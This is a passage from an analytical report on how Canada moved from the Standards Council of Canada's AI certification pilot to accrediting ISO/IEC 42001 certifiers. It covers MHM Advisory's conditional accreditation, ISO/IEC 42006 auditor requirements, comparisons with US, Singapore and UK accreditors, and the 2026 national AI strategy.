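In September 2025 Sartoretto, a communications adviser at SCC, gave a shorter account of the lessons. The pilot had led SCC to update its requirements, guidance and assessor training, tighten its expectations for evidence, and clarify what auditors need to know. Sartoretto also stressed AI inventories, data lineage (a record of where data came from and how it changed), and the risks of "model-as-a-service", in which a customer uses a model that a supplier runs.

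Sartoretto ties the organisation-level track to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the system-level track to ISO/IEC 17065, but the 2024 report names neither standard. Sartoretto also refers to system-level "reviews" of products and services, while the 2024 report describes an assessment of one recommender system. The 2025 article mentions data lineage and model-as-a-service, which the 2024 report does not name, and omits the accounting-firm conflict, which the 2024 report includes. These differences may exist because SCC combined the pilot's results with what it learned while building the accreditation programme, or because it described the pilot more neatly in hindsight.

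The 2024 report called for more testing in different sectors and found value in assessing both organisations and individual systems. Sartoretto's 2025 account goes further, arguing that because ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general, it should be paired in higher-risk uses with schemes for a particular sector or application. These schemes would add testable criteria and rules for choosing samples. Sartoretto compares them to food safety programmes and to chain-of-custody schemes in forestry, which track certified wood from the forest to the finished product.

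A sector scheme for bank lending could specify how many past decisions an auditor must examine, which groups of applicants to compare and what differences the bank must explain. Two certifiers would then be more likely to reach the same result, and an SCC assessor watching the audit would have specific requirements to check it against. The scheme could also address the problem that a well-run management system may still contain a harmful model.

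Pairing a general standard with system-level schemes makes more work for the organisation, especially if it has to satisfy several schemes with overlapping requirements. Someone also has to write each scheme and keep it up to date. There is still a good case for pairing, because a general standard cannot contain a useful test for every kind of AI. But that case is based more on reasoning and experience in other industries than on the pilot, which tried its system-level scheme on a low-risk recommender and not on lending.

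## From the pilot to accredited certifiers, 2024 to 2026

When the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) launched the pilot in 2022, it said that more certifiers and AI users would join from 2024. That expansion probably never happened. In September 2024, SCC still named EY as the only certifier and ATB Financial as the only organisation assessed, and it announced no further trials. It said it would next build a full accreditation programme, train its own assessors and bring in certifiers.

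MacCoon had promised an official launch in March 2025, but it is unclear whether SCC kept to that date. The first confirmed date is 16 July 2025, when SCC renewed the accreditation of MHM Advisory, a Calgary firm, with AI management systems in its scope. SCC must have started assessing MHM some time before that, so a March launch is plausible.

### MHM Advisory's conditional accreditation

MHM already held SCC accreditation, first granted in November 2023. Its June 2024 scope certificate covered cyber security and privacy but not AI (Standards Council of Canada, 2024). *Portée d'accréditation*, the French certificate of July 2025, adds ISO/IEC 42001 and lists the 2023 draft of ISO/IEC 42006 as the extra standard that MHM had to meet (Standards Council of Canada, 2025).

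The draft was out of date by then, because ISO and IEC had published the final ISO/IEC 42006 on 7 July, nine days before the accreditation date. In Sartoretto's article of September 2025, SCC vice-president Elias Rafoul said that SCC chose to accredit MHM while the standard was still in draft. He was probably referring to when SCC did the work, since switching to the final version at the last minute would have meant repeating some of it.

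The accreditation was also conditional. According to a note on the certificate, SCC still had to carry out an unspecified verification for MHM's AI and privacy programmes. SCC may not yet have watched MHM audit an AI management system, since the Standards Council of Canada (2024) marked some fields on another certifier's certificate "Granted with conditions subject to witnessing activities". MHM's privacy programme had a similar note in June 2024 and still had one 13 months later. Sartoretto does not mention the condition, which SCC may have lifted by September.

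Witnessing matters because an accreditor can't learn everything it needs from documents. Under NABCB's checklist, for example, a certifier sets out its documentation for each clause for assessors to review. But even when a procedure is well written, assessors need to witness an audit to see whether the team accepts vague answers from the client, chooses a sensible sample and follows up missing records.

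A new certifier needs a client before SCC can witness an audit, but many clients want a certifier that is already accredited. Conditional accreditation avoids this problem, though the first clients may then rely on auditors whom SCC has not yet observed auditing an AI management system.

Sartoretto wrote that MHM was moving to the final text and that SCC would assess all new applicants against it. She gave no date for the end of MHM's transition.

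### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

The 2025 ISO/IEC standard *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* sets minimum qualifications for AI auditors. Each needs an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of training and recent experience of management-system audits, totalling ten audit days or three audits.

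One year of AI experience is not much for someone judging a bank's credit models. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring more of the audit team. Every auditor must know the client's sector, but only the team as a whole needs deeper knowledge of risk assessment, data quality, bias and machine learning. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people to the relevant part of the management system. For a bank, a certifier could pair an information-security auditor with a data scientist who has built lending models.

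Audit team leaders normally need experience in audits supervised by someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have had that experience in 2025, so until the end of 2027 the standard accepts three audits of information-security management systems instead. This exception helps firms such as MHM, which already certified clients to the information-security standard, but it also means an organisation certified in 2026 may have had an audit team leader with little experience of auditing AI management.

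Besides the ban on advising clients, the impartiality rules bar a certifier from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name. A certifier may teach public courses that use generic material, but this exemption does not cover in-house training for a client. It may assess a client's readiness before the audit, but may not use that work to justify a shorter audit. It may not outsource certification work to another organisation, though it can hire individual outside auditors.

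A certifier can easily cut its price by spending fewer days with the client, but an auditor who spends two days at a large bank will have to accept many of the bank's claims without checking them. ISO and IEC therefore put mandatory rules on audit time in Annex A and worked examples in Annex B. The people who set the audit time must know the relevant AI standards, AI law, and the basic terms and risks of the client's sector.

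A client must also tell the certifier in advance if it cannot share confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

### Did the pilot provide enough evidence?

The pilot's evidence came from a single trial audit of a bank. Rafoul said that the pilot "gave enough evidence to set competence and witnessing expectations" before ISO and IEC finished ISO/IEC 42006.

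EY's team had more than 25 years of experience in audits and assessments, yet it had difficulty checking ATB's list of AI systems. This showed that the check is hard, but SCC would have had to compare several teams to learn how much experience an auditor needs to do it well. SCC's report also does not include the length of EY's audit, which would have helped other certifiers plan their own.

The evidence on witnessing is even weaker. SCC does not describe its assessors witnessing EY as they would witness an applicant for accreditation, and EY was allowed to help ATB in ways that an accredited certifier is not.

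Still, SCC had good reasons to accredit MHM. It could use ISO/IEC 17021-1 and an international draft written for AI certifiers, and it had already accredited MHM to certify other management systems. It also attached a condition to the accreditation. The pilot probably helped SCC's assessors learn where an AI audit can go wrong, but Rafoul gives the pilot too much credit for the decision.

### Who else certifies Canadian organisations

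MHM is the only certifier that SCC is known to have accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. SCC had other applicants in September 2025 and may have accredited some of them since.

PwC Canada announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 service in February 2026. CanadianSME's *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI* called it the first such "accreditation" service among North America's Big Four accounting firms, although PwC's service is certification. PwC Canada's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* refers to a "formal accredited certification audit" but does not name the accreditor. SCC is an obvious candidate, because it has accredited PwC to certify other management systems since 2003, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *Scope of Accreditation* (2024). But that accreditation began two decades before SCC's AI programme, so it does not show that SCC accredited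 PwC for ISO/IEC 42001.

PwC's long record qualifies SCC's warning about accounting firms, since their professional codes evidently do not prevent them from certifying management systems in general. PwC also meets the limit on advice by offering internal audits and help with designing an AI management system only to organisations it does not certify. MHM may also be an accounting firm, since its web domain contains "cpa", the usual abbreviation for chartered professional accountant. Particular rules in the professional codes, such as those on confidentiality, could still conflict with the requirements for certifiers.

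Canadian organisations can also use certifiers accredited abroad. KPMG Canada (2026) obtained its certificate from Schellman Compliance. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States accredited Schellman, according to *Schellman Becomes the First Accredited Certification Body to Launch ISO 42001* on the trade blog CertBetter. BSI, the British certifier, offers ISO/IEC 42001 certification in Canada and advertises its British, Dutch and American accreditations. Norway's DNV has certified Tundra Technical Solutions, its first Canadian client for the standard, though its announcement does not name DNV's accreditor.

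Canadian organisations therefore did not need to wait for SCC. Its programme may matter more to smaller Canadian certifiers such as MHM, which can now be accredited in Canada.

### How far ahead Canada was

ANAB opened its ISO/IEC 42001 programme in January 2024, about a month after the standard appeared, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* by ANSI, the American standards institute. SCC had hoped to be ready that quickly but was still writing up its pilot. ANSI counted 15 certifiers that had applied to ANAB. One of them, the Swiss firm SGS, announced its accreditation in April 2025 in *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001*, before MHM received its own.

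Singapore also opened its programme before SCC's planned date. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) invited applications from 17 February 2025. Like SCC, the Council used an unpublished version of ISO/IEC 42006, but it chose the final draft, which is normally much closer to the published text than the 2023 version on MHM's certificate. The notice does not mention a pilot. By September, Singapore had accredited SGS, according to SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 Trustworthy Certification in the Age of AI* (2025).

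Britain took longer. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, UKAS, gave its first accreditation to BSI in November 2025, about four months after MHM's.

| Accreditor | Programme opened | Early accreditation | AI text for certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAB (United States) | January 2024 | SGS, announced April 2025; Schellman was first | Not stated |
| Singapore Accreditation Council | February 2025 | SGS, by September 2025 | Final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 |
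| SCC (Canada) | Planned for March 2025 | MHM, July 2025, with conditions | 2023 draft of ISO/IEC 42006 |
| UKAS (Britain) | Pilot first, then open applications | BSI, November 2025 | ISO/IEC 42006, as published |

SCC began its prototype in 2020, but the United States and Singapore opened their programmes before Canada did. The early start may have given SCC useful experience, but Canada did not gain a clear lead in accredited certification.

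UKAS also designed its pilot differently from SCC's. Several certifiers took part, and UKAS assessed BSI during and after the pilot, so the work could lead directly to an accreditation. In Canada, EY acted as a trial certifier, and SCC later accredited another firm. Including several certifiers also gives an accreditor a better chance to see whether different teams interpret a requirement the same way. UKAS has since finished the pilot, and its ordinary operations team now handles applications, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. UKAS has also accredited other firms, including LRQA and TÜV UK.

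SCC also used its pilot to study ATB's risk scores and one of the bank's AI systems. That work did little to make accredited services available sooner, though it may have been worthwhile.

### Canada's influence abroad

SCC has publicised the pilot. MacCoon described it for Britain's AI Standards Hub ahead of a webinar, and Sartoretto's article appeared in the members' news of the International Accreditation Forum, a worldwide association of accreditation bodies. SCC writes that the pilot supported Canada's contribution to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, where there was interest in how Canada was preparing for ISO/IEC 42001. SCC does not name a decision or document that changed as a result.

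SCC's 2024 report lists MacCoon as convenor of the Asia-Pacific accreditors' AI working group, where she could help shape how accreditors in the region assess AI certifiers. Her role is better evidence of influence, but SCC does not say what the group has produced or whether she got the role because of the pilot.

The pilot's effect on Britain and the United States is harder to trace. At the launch, the Responsible AI Institute said that SCC would share the results with UKAS and ANSI. Both countries now accredit AI certifiers, but UKAS does not mention Canada in its announcement of BSI's accreditation or its account of its own pilot. UKAS may have learned from SCC privately, or it may have run its own pilot simply because the standard was new.

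Canada's contribution to ISO/IEC 42006 is also uncertain. The standard's foreword credits Subcommittee 42, the joint AI committee, without naming countries, so it does not show whether Canada had a role. SCC does not report that the pilot's comments changed the text. So far, there is good evidence that SCC attracted attention and held a useful position, but little evidence that the pilot changed certification practice in other countries.

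### What a certificate is for without AIDA

After AIDA lapsed, certification depended on customer demand. Costa said MHM's clients ask where their data is, what happens to it and whether models "are trained responsibly". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can partly address these concerns by showing that an independent auditor checked how a supplier manages its data and AI. It can also save the supplier from answering every customer's questions from scratch.

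KPMG Canada presents its own certificate as more than a matter of compliance. Its spokesperson, Mr. Sadek, said that leaders can move faster when they can see how their organisation uses AI and who is accountable for it. The argument is reasonable, but KPMG offers no comparison with uncertified firms.

A public body could also ask AI suppliers for an accredited certificate during procurement, though it would still need to check the product itself.

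ISO/IEC 42006 should make it easier for exporters to have a certificate accepted abroad, because it gives accreditors a common basis for judging certifiers. In *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), the British accountants' body ICAEW describes mutual recognition as one of the standard's aims.

The potential market in Canada is growing but was still fairly small in 2025. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The federal government wants to raise that share to 60% by 2034, which could give certifiers many more clients.

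### The 2026 strategy and a new product certification

That target comes from the national AI strategy, "AI for All", which Prime Minister Mark Carney unveiled on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Government of Canada promises to renew funding for SCC's AI programme to help Canada shape global standards and to support testing and certification, but does not give an amount. The strategy's key actions on safety and trust include laws on privacy and online safety, but not a replacement for AIDA's general duties on high-impact systems.

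The government also plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme "to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products in the marketplace". As of June, it had not specified a standard, certifier or opening date for the programme, and progress since then is unclear. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described the whole strategy as "light on timelines and details".

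ISO/IEC 42001 could not do this job by itself, because it applies to organisations. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, but the standard also allows a product scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests. The government could therefore require a developer to have a certified management system and then test the product separately. SCC's pilot tried something similar when it assessed both ATB and its recommender system, though the government has not said it will follow this model.

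A product label could affect the market more than ISO/IEC 42001 has. In *AI for All Businesses*, the law firm BCF expects the label to create a two-tier system for AI products. If customers expect the label, small developers may have to pay for certification even though no law requires it. The cost would depend largely on how much testing the government demands and whether it accepts certificates that developers already hold.

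*Canada's National AI Strategy*, a paper from the accountants' body CPA Ontario, argues that Canada cannot govern AI in isolation or become an outlier, and welcomes the national strategy's references to international standards. Accounting firms sell certification, so some of CPA Ontario's members could benefit. The argument is still a good one for exporters, who would otherwise have to satisfy a Canadian label as well as foreign requirements.

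There is also a case for public testing, which the strategy supports with $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Institute is to study emerging risks and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". A public institute does not depend on fees from the company whose model it tests, and one good evaluation could help thousands of businesses that use the same model. Certifiers are not set up to do this work. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, says that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001, not AI audits in general.

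However, the Institute could not test every AI product on the Canadian market or check how each business used it. A bank might buy a model that performed well in public tests and then use it for an untested purpose. The Institute might never hear of the new use, but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could find that the bank had no process for approving it.
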